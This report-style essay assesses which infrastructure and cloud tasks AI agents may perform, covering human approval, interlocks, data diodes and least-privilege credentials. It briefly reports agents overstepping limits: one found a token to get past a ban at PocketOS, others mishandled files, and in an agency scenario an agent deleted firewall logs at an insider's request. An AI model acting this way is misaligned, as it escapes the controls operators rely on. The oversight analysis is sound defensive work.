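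At the hypothetical waterworks, the operator doesn't let the agent change the chlorine dose or the next morning's maintenance, because both changes are tightly coupled. Changes to maintenance that is at least three days away are linear and loosely coupled, so the agent needs human approval for them at first and can later make them without it.

Some of these thresholds are value judgements. Anyone can check the time estimates against the plant, and the cut-off for complexity is a convention, but people have to decide where "serious" begins because it can't be measured. A reasonable line is a death, a permanent injury, or the loss of an essential service for a day. The acceptable failure rate and how much to give up to avoid a risk are also choices.

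Setting limits on what agents may do also requires deciding whose harm counts. Perrow distinguished operators, users (such as passengers), bystanders, and future generations, and worried most about the last two. He left out the operators, which an employer could hardly do. A board or regulator that answers to the people at risk should set these limits in writing before anyone rates a task.

### What six security agencies advise

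Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026 (NCSC-NZ, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would rule out using agents for any task whose worst outcome is serious, even with human approval. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs to be done at all.

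Within the permitted tasks, the agencies recommend classing each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. They say a person should approve high-impact actions in advance, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Approval is needed even under the rule about low-risk tasks, because a harmless task can contain a dangerous step. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has permission to write almost anywhere. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

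The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The Princeton tests support this, since even the most accurate agent tested was a poor judge of when to ask for help.

The agencies accept human approval for deleting critical records. The decision table is stricter, and under it agents may not run any irreversible command that could do serious harm. A person has to enter the deletion command personally, which is slower than approving a request and harder to do without thinking. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents as well as human approval, but that agreement adds little if the agents run on the same model.

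The guidance contains no accident figures and does not define "low-risk", so two operators could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same pump. Its main contribution to the ratings is to account for attackers. Someone can hide instructions in an email that an agent reads, so the worst credible outcome has to include whatever the agent could do under an attacker's commands.

### What an approver needs

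An approver can stop a wrong command only if they have enough time to examine it, information from a source other than the agent, and the skill to refuse.

Reviewers quickly run out of time. Staff at the waterworks need 20 minutes to diagnose a low chlorine reading, so one person working an eight-hour shift without breaks or other duties could do 24 such checks. If the agent sends 200 requests in that shift, the reviewer will approve at least 176 of them after only a glance.

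*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request did not make clear what would happen to the files. For example, a request might show only the name of a script, and approving it would run whatever code the script contained. Because the paper covers only reports of mishandled files, it does not show how often approval works.

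According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue, in which people get used to requests and stop reading them, as a core weakness. OpenAI's agent Operator asks for approval before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk jobs. Sorting actions this way reduces the number of requests, which probably helps approvers more than warning them to stay alert.

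*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, is slightly more encouraging. Participants checked an agent's work more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. People may therefore look harder at a chlorine dose than at a web page. But some lapses in checking were unintentional, and participants kept approving actions while checking only whether the result seemed to work. A visible failure could make them careful again, but at a waterworks that failure could do serious harm.

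The approver's information matters as much as their attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a person in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop". It reviews research in which people accepted wrong suggestions from automatic systems, and agreed more readily when they saw a suggestion before forming their own view. Experienced programmers also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. As a simple precaution, the approver at the waterworks could read the analyser directly and write down the dose they would choose before seeing the agent's.

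The skill to refuse is the hardest of the three to keep. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the jobs they could not automate. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments. After months of only watching, the same person may overshoot and make the process swing back and forth. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

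Watching a task does not replace practising it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's deepest objection is that a person can't check a computer's decisions as they happen, because the computer may decide faster and take more into account. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which is a poor test if the owner installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The objection is strongest for continuous control. A planner can still check an agent's maintenance calendar properly, because the planner has time to review it and knows what a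 sensible one looks like.

Adding a checker can make things worse. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge describes, a system performed worse with a computer's help because the operator still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer. In another experiment, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit simulator. Whoever deploys an agent should therefore test the approver as well as the agent.

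One way to test approvers is to slip wrong requests in among the real ones and count how many they refuse. If an approver refuses all 30 wrong requests, the upper bound on the share they miss is about 10 per cent, by the same 3/*n* rule as for agents. Bainbridge warns that faking computer failures in normal work teaches people to distrust the computer, so a simulator is a better place for this test. Staff also need to know that nobody will blame them for a refusal that turns out to be unnecessary, as on the aircraft carriers.

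### Why approval fails under tight coupling

Approval takes time, so it works only when

*time to reach the approver + time to grasp the situation + time to check the command < time the process can wait.*

People tend to forget that an approver needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An approver whom the agent interrupts in the middle of another job starts without that feel. At Three Mile Island, an approver would have had two or three minutes, and refusing would not have been safe either, because doing nothing also led to harm. Someone in that position will probably approve the action without knowing whether it is safe.

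Some tightly coupled commands are not urgent. An approver can take all morning to review the deletion of an old database, but once the deletion runs, there is no time to correct a mistaken approval. If the agent proposes a wrong command once in 1,000 requests and the approver misses one wrong command in ten, one request in 10,000 causes harm. That rate may be acceptable for a customer database, but it rises to one in 1,000 if the approver stops reading the requests.

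Bainbridge concludes that if failures develop within seconds and without warning, a plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For slightly slower failures, well-rehearsed manual responses can give operators more time.

The automatic response can be simple. A relief valve or a protective relay follows one short rule, which engineers can test in nearly every condition it will meet. The waterworks could install a valve that closes the tank's outlet whenever a separate analyser there reads too low or too high. The valve would close after about 35 minutes, well before the harm begins at 50. It is faster than the staff because it can close before the cause is found. Staff could then spend their 20 minutes on the diagnosis while the town draws on the reserve tank.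 As long as that tank is full, changing the dose becomes loosely coupled, and the decision moves from "withhold" to "allow with approval".

Fixed devices fail too, as the relief valve at Three Mile Island did, and they can also cause accidents. Ohio University retells Perrow's account of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where a safety committee had insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet that did not appear on the blueprints. One came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. An automatic device deserves trust only if it is on the blueprints and staff test it regularly.

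Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, recommend human approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring a service after a failure. They recommend full automation by AI where people are physically too slow, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds. The AI would work within preset limits, with a fallback if it failed. They also cite an international technical report on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that do not use AI.

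Like Bainbridge, they advise against using a person as the safeguard at that speed. If someone can write the rule down, a fixed device is a better replacement than AI because it is more predictable. If the best response depends on too many things for a short rule, AI inside hard limits may be the only option, and the operator should then judge its safety by those limits.

### Making a ban hold

Telling an agent not to do something is a weak ban if the agent can find a token that allows the action, like the one at PocketOS. A ban is effective when the command cannot reach the equipment even if the agent tries to send it.

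The simplest measure is to give the agent no account on the control system. The six agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity with the fewest possible permissions, and that credentials expire when a job is finished. The system should check permission at every request, not only at the start, and no agent should be able to change its own permissions or alter the logs. After PocketOS, it would also be sensible to search every computer the agent can read for forgotten passwords and tokens.

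Credentials can leak, so a plant with dangerous equipment also needs a physical barrier. An agent that only gives advice needs data from the plant but has no reason to send anything back. A data diode enforces this one-way flow. It has a light transmitter on the plant's side of an optical cable and only a receiver on the other, so the plant can send readings out but cannot receive commands through it, even if the agent has found a password. Commands could still enter by other routes, such as a supplier's remote maintenance link or an engineer's laptop. Control software also needs updates from outside, which someone has to check and carry in.

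Interlocks, devices that block an action while some condition holds, protect the equipment from a command that gets past other safeguards. At the waterworks, a single key could fit every pump's isolating switch but unlock only one at a time, so that nobody could take two pumps out of service together. Software cannot reset an interlock that is wired separately from the network. Leveson and colleagues consider interlocks, and designs that remove the hazard, more effective than backup equipment and usually cheaper. A dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount of chlorine needs no overdose alarm, although it does not prevent a dose that is too low. Bainbridge says such checks should generally apply to the effect of an action, not to the steps leading up to it. This suits agents because nobody can predict which steps an agent will take.

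A ban also fails if nobody can do the job without the agent. Suppose the waterworks lets an agent advise on every chlorine dose, and after three years the staff type in whatever it recommends. The agent still has no access to the pumps, but in practice it sets the dose. Bainbridge recommends letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She also favours wiring the most important readings directly to the display, so that staff can still see them when the computer fails. Staff can't use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses.

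Keeping staff trained costs money, and the cost does not fall as the automation improves. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their staff get the least practice. An operator who counts saved wages as the benefit of an agent should first subtract the cost of this training.

Finally, someone should test whether the ban works. The six agencies recommend regularly checking whether an agent can get around its safeguards. For example, an operator could leave a working password where the agent will find it on a copy of the system, then give the agent a task that the password would make easier.

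### Do bans cost lives or money?

Leveson and colleagues observe that the surest way to keep a chemical plant safe is not to build it, but then it produces no chemicals. Keeping tasks from agents also means losing their benefits, which can include safety. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff, banning it from the task leads to more mistakes. These are easy to overlook because nobody investigates whether an agent might have avoided an accident.

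A ban on commands usually takes away less of an agent's usefulness than it seems to, since the agent can still diagnose faults and advise. The only benefit lost is that of having the agent act directly instead of a person acting on its advice. At the waterworks, most of the time saved comes from faster diagnosis, which the ban still allows.

Sometimes the difference is still large, and some invented figures show what the operator then has to weigh. Suppose staff errors in a task kill one person every 20 years, or 0.05 people a year. An agent would halve that, saving 0.025 lives a year, but would add a small yearly chance *q* of an accident that kills 100. The ban costs lives on average only if

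*100 × q < 0.025, so q < 1 in 4,000 a year.*

By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the chance is this low would take 12,000 plant-years without such an accident, which no trial will provide. If an interlock limits the worst possible accident to a single death, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 40 a year, and 120 plant-years would be enough. A group of 120 similar plants could collect those in a year, though the evidence would be less convincing if they all ran the same model. An operator who thinks a ban is too expensive will therefore often do better to make the worst possible accident less severe than to argue about the agent's success rate.

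This calculation is a little unfair to agents, because *q* should count only the risk the agent adds, and nobody has shown that people's own chance of causing the large accident is below 1 in 4,000 either. People do have a long record at many plants, which an agent running on a model released this spring does not. Putting the burden of proof on agents because they are new is still a value judgement.

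The calculation also treats 100 deaths in one accident as equal to 100 separate deaths. Perrow disagreed with risk assessors about this. In Ohio University's example, 50 road deaths across a state over a holiday weekend count the same as 50 deaths in a town of 100 people, which would devastate the town. Anyone who agrees with Perrow will want *q* to be even lower.

The objection succeeds when people do worse than the agent on the same staged faults, no fixed device can do the job, and hard limits cap the harm. An unstaffed pumping station two hours' drive from the nearest technician might qualify. Without an agent that can start the standby pump, a hospital served by the station would lose water for two hours whenever the main pump stopped at night for a reason that no simple rule covers. An agent allowed to start the standby pump but never stop it could keep the hospital supplied.

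Permission of this kind and bans should both expire on a fixed date, because they depend on comparisons that new models will make out of date. In the meantime, the operator can measure how much harm a ban does. Whenever staff take over a fault that the agent has already diagnosed, they can record how long the agent's recommendation was pending, whether it was right, and what effects the delay had.

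## Tasks in power grids, chemical plants, waterworks and nuclear stations

Operators lose more by withholding some tasks from AI agents than by withholding others. In physical infrastructure, the tasks range from forecasting tomorrow's demand for electricity to cooling a reactor. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published the fullest official advice on these tasks in December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the sensors, controllers and software that run physical processes.

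### Official advice and EU law

The nine agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's equipment into layers.

| Level | What it contains | Example of AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Field devices, such as sensors and valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
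| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and language models that improve workflows or analyse plant data |

Predictive models typically work in levels 0 to 3, and language models in levels 4 and 5, perhaps using data exported from the plant. The level is only a rough guide to the danger. For example, a maintenance calendar sits on the business network, but an agent that edits it can still leave a town with too few working pumps.

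The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They don't define a safety decision, but bypassing an emergency shutdown is clearly one, and changing a chlorine dose may be. They are less worried about the small predictive models in local controllers, which they list among the established or potential uses of AI.

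The warning about "tighter coupling of actions" also comes from this guidance, in which the agencies link it to cascading failure but give no case or figure. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them and because AI may respond too slowly. The second reason is a poor argument for adding a person, who is usually even slower. For a fast process, it better supports using conventional automation, which the agencies also want operators to keep as a fallback.

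The guidance is voluntary, but the EU AI Act of 2024 is binding. As Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, the Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service. This probably includes software that decides when to cut off electricity customers, but not software that only drafts maintenance reports. Chemical plants are not on the list, though other rules may cover them.

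The Act does not forbid fully automatic operation. Developers of high-risk systems must document them, make them robust, monitor them in use and report serious incidents. They must also design the systems so that people with the right training and authority can oversee them, where relevant with built-in limits that the AI cannot override. An operator could meet all these conditions and still give an agent a task that the decision table withholds, because the Act regulates how people build and supervise a system and does not list forbidden commands.

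### Verdicts on twelve tasks

The verdicts below come from applying the decision table to a typical plant. Where the verdict is "withhold", the agent may still read the instruments and give advice.

| Task | Worst credible outcome | Can people undo it in time? | Interactions | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting the next day's electricity demand | Serious: too few power stations ready | Yes, during the day | Linear | Approval, then outright |
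| Switching grid equipment out for planned work | Serious | Yes, while nothing else is faulty | Complex | Approval |
| Cutting off electricity customers in an emergency | Serious | No | Complex | Withhold |
| Restarting a grid after a blackout | Serious | No | Complex | Withhold |
| Adjusting a chemical process within hard limits | Minor: wasted steam or product | Yes | Complex | Outright, after trials |
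| Adjusting a chemical process without such limits | Serious: fire or explosion | Yes, if the process is slow | Complex | Approval |
| Changing or bypassing a safety instrumented system | Serious | No | Complex | Withhold |
| Planning waterworks maintenance at least three days ahead | Serious | Yes | Linear | Approval, then outright |
| Changing a chlorine dose | Serious | No | Complex | Withhold |
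| Searching a nuclear station's records | Minor | Yes | Linear | Outright, after trials |
| Planning a nuclear station's maintenance | Serious | Yes, before work starts | Complex | Approval |
| Operating a reactor or its emergency cooling | Serious | No | Complex | Withhold |

An operator should check every entry against its own plant, especially the time available. "Hard limits" in the fifth row means limits that the agent cannot change and that rule out serious harm by themselves. Few plants will have these without some engineering work.

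### Power grids

Two large blackouts differed greatly in how much time operators had to act and in what they could not see. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) covers the first, which began in Ohio and affected about 50 million people. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, covers the second, which cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Some of the details below come from a summary of the 472-page ENTSO-E report in the trade publication Digital Substation.

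| | North America, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voltage before the collapse | Too low | Too high |
| Time available | 60 minutes from the first major line failure to the one that set off the cascade | 32 seconds from the first large loss of generation to full blackout |
| What operators could not see | That their alarm system had stopped | The output of small solar installations |
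| What might have helped | Cutting off some customers | Connecting more equipment that lowers voltage |
| Time to restore power | Up to four days in parts of the United States | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |

**Forecasting** is the safest of the four grid tasks. A bad forecast uses up some of the grid's margin, but staff can usually correct for it as the day goes on. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the 2003 blackout began, forecast too little demand on each of the four days up to 14 August, as the weather got hotter and its peak demand rose by 20 per cent. Other large Midwestern operators also forecast too little. Yet at 15:05 on the day of the blackout, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible faults.

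Forecasts are also easy to check, because the actual demand is known the next day. After a year of daily forecasts with no serious miss, the upper bound on the chance of a serious miss on any given day is about 1 in 120 by the 3/*n* rule. The bound for heatwaves would be much higher, because a year has few of them. The operator should therefore keep approving the agent's forecasts in extreme weather for longer than on ordinary days.

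**Routine switching** can remove equipment that the grid needs a few hours later, although it too looks harmless. On the day of the 2003 blackout, four or five capacitor banks, which support the voltage, were out of service around Cleveland and Akron for routine inspection. In Spain, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, because the voltage had dropped during a period of instability. This was reasonable at the time. When the voltage later climbed, only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff could not switch in the rest by hand quickly enough.

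The same command can therefore be right at noon and dangerous half an hour later. An agent could propose routine switching for a person to approve, but it should lose even this access as soon as a line fails or the voltage becomes unstable. Nobody can review a request in 32 seconds, so a fixed device that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set level is better than relying on human approval. ENTSO-E considers the remedies for this kind of blackout already technically feasible.

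**Emergency load shedding** (cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid) is the hardest case, because a faster decision might have prevented the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy's alarm system stopped working at about 14:14, and nobody in the control room realised. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and failed, and each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The overloaded Sammis-Star line failed at 16:05:57, and the collapse spread across the region within minutes. The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed could have averted the blackout.

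The operators had plenty of clues that something was wrong. A neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had tripped, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his screen showed nothing wrong. Staff at the Perry nuclear station called repeatedly about strange voltages. The pens on the control room's charts were drawing flat lines, apparently unnoticed. Computer staff had restarted the failed server but had not checked with the operators that the alarms were back. The shift supervisor did not tell his manager that they seemed to be losing the system until about 15:45, which left about 20 minutes to act.

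An agent might have put these clues together much sooner. MISO, which coordinated the region's grid companies, received alarms about FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. An agent can do thousands of such look-ups without tiring. It would have needed the neighbours' data and notes of the phone calls, because FirstEnergy's alarms alone would have shown no sign of trouble. It would also have had to deal with false clues, such as a tree-trimming crew's report that named the wrong line.

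Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, would also let agents act on such diagnoses. They argue that human experts know only their own specialism and have biases, while an agent can combine many sources and respond faster. The Ohio control room illustrates these limits of human experts well. But their paper reviews earlier publications and does not test an agent on a grid or in a plant. They also acknowledge that most current applications only detect and interpret faults, and that people still decide what to do about them.

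There are good reasons to keep it that way for load shedding. The 1,500 megawatts were about 22 per cent of the demand around Cleveland and Akron that day, so shedding that much on a false alarm would have blacked out a large part of both cities. The figure also comes from modelling after the event, and the amount needed grew quickly as more lines failed. An agent with permission to act might not have helped much anyway, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and had to send staff to switch off the others.

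In the 2025 blackout, relays in Spain and Portugal automatically disconnected customers, but ENTSO-E says this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. It may even have added to the problem, since lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. An agent that had learned from the 2003 blackout to disconnect customers early would therefore have responded wrongly in 2025.

Fixed relays are better suited to most of this work. One type disconnects chosen blocks of customers when the local voltage stays at about 90 per cent of normal for several seconds. Another disconnects customers when the grid's frequency drops, which happens when demand exceeds supply. In North America, this type usually starts disconnecting customers at 59.3 hertz, just under the normal 60, and cuts off more if the frequency keeps falling. Cleveland and Akron had no such voltage relays in 2003, and the Task Force thought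 the relays might have prevented the cascade.

Relays protect the grid only as well as their settings allow. In 2003 some power stations disconnected before load shedding could restore the balance. According to Digital Substation, many generators in Spain had protective settings that did not match the rules or the needs of the grid, and at least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable requirements. An agent could do the slow, dull work of comparing thousands of settings with the rules, and it would not need permission to change them. An engineer would still have to confirm each apparent error, because some generators may have a legitimate exemption.

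**Restarting a grid** takes hours, but each step can fail in seconds. Staff start a few power stations, connect some customers to them, and enlarge this island piece by piece. If they connect too many customers at once, the frequency drops, the generators disconnect to prevent damage, and the island loses power again. The decision table therefore requires a person to send each command, which is slightly stricter than Sharma and Pursiainen, who would accept human approval. The agent can still work out the order of steps and check it against a model of the grid.

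An agent also needs electricity and a network connection, which a blackout may cut off. An operator who relies on an agent for the restart should be able to run it on site from batteries and practise restarting without it. Digital Substation calls for compulsory tests every three years to check whether power stations can start without outside electricity. Running these tests with and without the agent's advice would show whether the advice saves time.

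### Chemical plants

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, provides the best evidence against banning AI from all direct control. Since early 2022, an AI system there has been adjusting two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of JSR Corporation until April 2022. The engineering company Yokogawa supplied the AI, which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018 (Yokogawa, 2022).

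The plant's conventional automation had been unable to handle the two valves. Operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The AI uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. It trained on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's data.

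For the next six months, the AI only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The AI then ran the valves by itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product below standard. It resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of operation. Over that period, outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the column used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. By the time ENEOS presented the case at Yokogawa's 2026 conference, the AI had been running for more than four years.

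Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional control. The ENEOS manager who presented the case said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

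All of this comes from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The accounts also differ. The 2023 announcement says the same AI model could stay in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown, while the later account says a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old version would still have worked. But if the model was replaced, the 840 hours are evidence about the earlier version.

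One of the plant's staff puts the AI's reliability at 100 per cent. Even four years of continuous running without a failure would be only about 35,000 hours, which by the 3/*n* rule shows a failure rate no higher than about one per 11,700 hours. That is well short of what even the lowest safety integrity level requires. The record therefore supports letting the AI adjust the valves, but not removing the interlocks.

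The case also challenges the decision table. Reusing waste heat and adjusting two valves that affect the same level are signs of complexity. An overfilled distillation tower caused the explosion at Texas City, and if an error at Yokkaichi could do similar harm, the table would indefinitely require a person to approve every adjustment. ENEOS stopped requiring approval after six months, and nothing went wrong.

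Four good years are weak evidence about such a rare accident. A better defence of ENEOS's decision is that hard limits can keep even the worst command from doing serious damage. If the two valves cannot overfill the column at any permitted setting, the worst outcome is wasted steam or a spoiled batch, and the task moves to the "minor" row. The companies have not said whether their limits prevent overfilling. An engineer could check on the simulator by holding both valves at every combination of their permitted extremes and watching the level in the column.

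A language-model agent would need much more evidence than this controller did. The Yokkaichi system receives readings and sets two valves. It cannot search a computer for passwords, misread an email or ask another agent for help. Engineers can test it across the whole range of both valves. A general agent has far more possible actions, and its behaviour can change with the wording of a request. If operators want a language model to help with such a process, it could suggest a new target level for a person to approve and a narrow controller to maintain.

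ENEOS chose this column because conventional automation had failed there, and it did not replace controllers that already worked. The nine agencies likewise advise operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before turning to AI. A plant that follows this advice will find fewer uses for AI, but the benefit is more likely to justify the risk in those that remain.

Staff sometimes temporarily bypass a safety instrumented system to test or repair an instrument. The bypass does no immediate damage, so a mistake may go unnoticed until the process needs the protection.

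Short bypasses matter more than they seem to. In the earlier example, a shutdown system that missed 1 in 100 dangerous commands let one through about every 25 years. If staff leave that system bypassed for 1 per cent of the time, or just under four days a year, then

*share missed = 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02*

and a dangerous command gets through about every 12 or 13 years. Four days of bypass a year have roughly doubled the risk.

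This calculation assumes that dangerous commands and bypasses coincide only by chance, but if the same agent controls both, a single mistake could cause both. For example, an agent that mistakes a real rise in level for a sensor fault could bypass the shutdown and keep filling the tower. An agent that adjusts a process should therefore be unable to alter the system that protects people from its mistakes.

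An AI agent can still help with bypasses that people have made and forgotten, like the closed valves at Three Mile Island. With read-only access, it could list every open bypass at each shift change, along with who is responsible for it and when it should end. Staff should also keep their own list in case the agent leaves one out.

### Waterworks

A controller as narrow as the one that succeeded at Yokkaichi might also be able to set a chlorine dose, but that task is harder for two reasons. An instrument can measure a column's liquid level directly, while staff at the invented waterworks measure the chlorine late and don't measure the germs at all. A chemical company can also hold back a bad batch, but a waterworks has only minutes to hold back unsafe water.

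Hard limits also help less here. A ceiling on the dose prevents an overdose, but no fixed minimum suits both a clear river and a muddy one, because a minimum high enough for the worst storm might be too much in dry weather. The staff and their conventional controller should therefore keep setting the dose, at least until the waterworks has the automatic outlet valve.

Maintenance planning suits agents much better, and CISA's guidance includes an invented example that a waterworks could adapt. In it, an organisation wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, to reduce downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The AI can read the plant's data but cannot change anything in the plant. Every input and output goes into a log, and a separate statistical check looks for unusual predictions.

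The only risk given in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. The AI could also fail to predict a breakdown, and staff might skip an inspection because they trust it. A waterworks could guard against this second risk by letting the agent bring inspections forward but not postpone them beyond the manufacturer's interval.

False warnings also take healthy pumps out of service for inspection. The agencies advise comparing the number of false warnings with how often real faults occur. Suppose a water company has 50 pumps, of which one will fail next month. If its agent detects 90 per cent of coming failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy pumps, it will produce on average 0.9 correct warnings and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 false ones, so only about 27 per cent of its warnings will be right.

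Such an agent is still useful if a crew can check a pump's vibration in ten minutes without stopping the pump. If the crew instead spends a day dismantling the pump after every warning, most of that work will be on healthy pumps, and the company will often be a pump short. The person who approves the agent's schedule should therefore ask for the quick check first. The company can stop requiring approval once its records show how many warnings were right and how many failures the agent missed.

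### Nuclear stations

Ten nuclear plants with 19 reactors shut down during the 2003 blackout, including Perry, whose staff had been warning FirstEnergy. Perry's protective equipment disconnected the plant when the grid frequency fell too far, as designed. This required no AI, and an agent that hesitated or tried to keep the plant running could only have made things worse.

Cooling the core after a shutdown is less simple. Emergency cooling, as at Three Mile Island, has nearly every sign of complexity and leaves almost no time to correct a wrong command. It also requires the kind of safety decisions that the nine agencies want to keep from language models. An agent may show operators which readings contradict each other, but it should have no connection that would let it start or stop a pump.

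The agent's advice can itself do harm in such an emergency if operators follow a confident recommendation based on a false reading. Pointing out conflicting readings, such as a full pressurizer alongside falling pressure, would be safer than naming a single cause. A station could test this on its training simulator by giving half the crews an agent and comparing how long crews with and without one take to find the fault.

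Planning maintenance is less urgent but still needs a person's approval. An error could take two backup systems out of service at the same time, or leave valves closed after a test. Staff have days to find such a mistake before the work starts, which makes the task loosely coupled. But so many systems in a nuclear station depend on one another that a person should keep approving the schedules, even after many good ones.

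The most promising work for an agent is reviewing the station's records. It could at least group reports by the type of valve or instrument involved and show engineers that the same failure had happened at another plant with the same equipment, even though Perrow thought people could pick out a warning like the one before Three Mile Island only in hindsight.

An operator could test this by giving the agent only the reports from before a known accident and checking how high it ranks the relevant warning. A less famous fault from the station's own archive would be a fairer test than Three Mile Island, because any current model's training data includes accounts of that accident. The operator should also count how many harmless reports the agent ranks above the warning, because engineers have time to follow up only a few.

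## Tasks in cloud services, networks and payment systems

Software companies already give AI agents more freedom than a nuclear station could, partly because staff can undo much digital work. A restarted server comes back in a few minutes, and engineers can usually replace a faulty release with the previous one. But some commands in a cloud service or a bank are irreversible and can affect millions of customers within seconds.

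The threshold suggested earlier for a serious outcome does not cover financial losses, so the decision table needs an addition for the tasks below. For these tasks, a financial loss also counts as serious if the company or its customers could not absorb it.

### Agents that respond to incidents

When a cloud service slows down or stops, an alarm goes to the engineer on call. The engineer works out whether the alarm is real, what has broken and which customers are affected, and then tries to restore the service. Companies have started to delegate the diagnosis to AI agents.

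Amazon's Kiro team makes an AI tool for programmers and uses it to investigate faults in its own service. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when an AI model's answers were stalling partway through. An agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem and recommended a next step. The engineer on call decided what to do.

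The team still keeps most repairs from the agent. The agent has read-only credentials for the cloud accounts, and an engineer decides whether to fix a bug or pass the fault to another team. Engineers also review the playbooks (written procedures) that the agent drafts after an unfamiliar incident.

This is a vendor's account of its own product, and one quick diagnosis is little evidence of how often the agent is right. Somarouthu also reports that 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls only read data. But the remaining 31 in every 1,000 do something else, and a single deletion among them could do more harm than the other 30 together, so the read-only credentials are much better protection than the high share of calls that only read data.

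Google has stronger evidence, also about its own tools, because it ran a controlled comparison. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that showing engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10 per cent. A tool that builds a dashboard for each incident cut that time by about 44 per cent in the incidents it supported.

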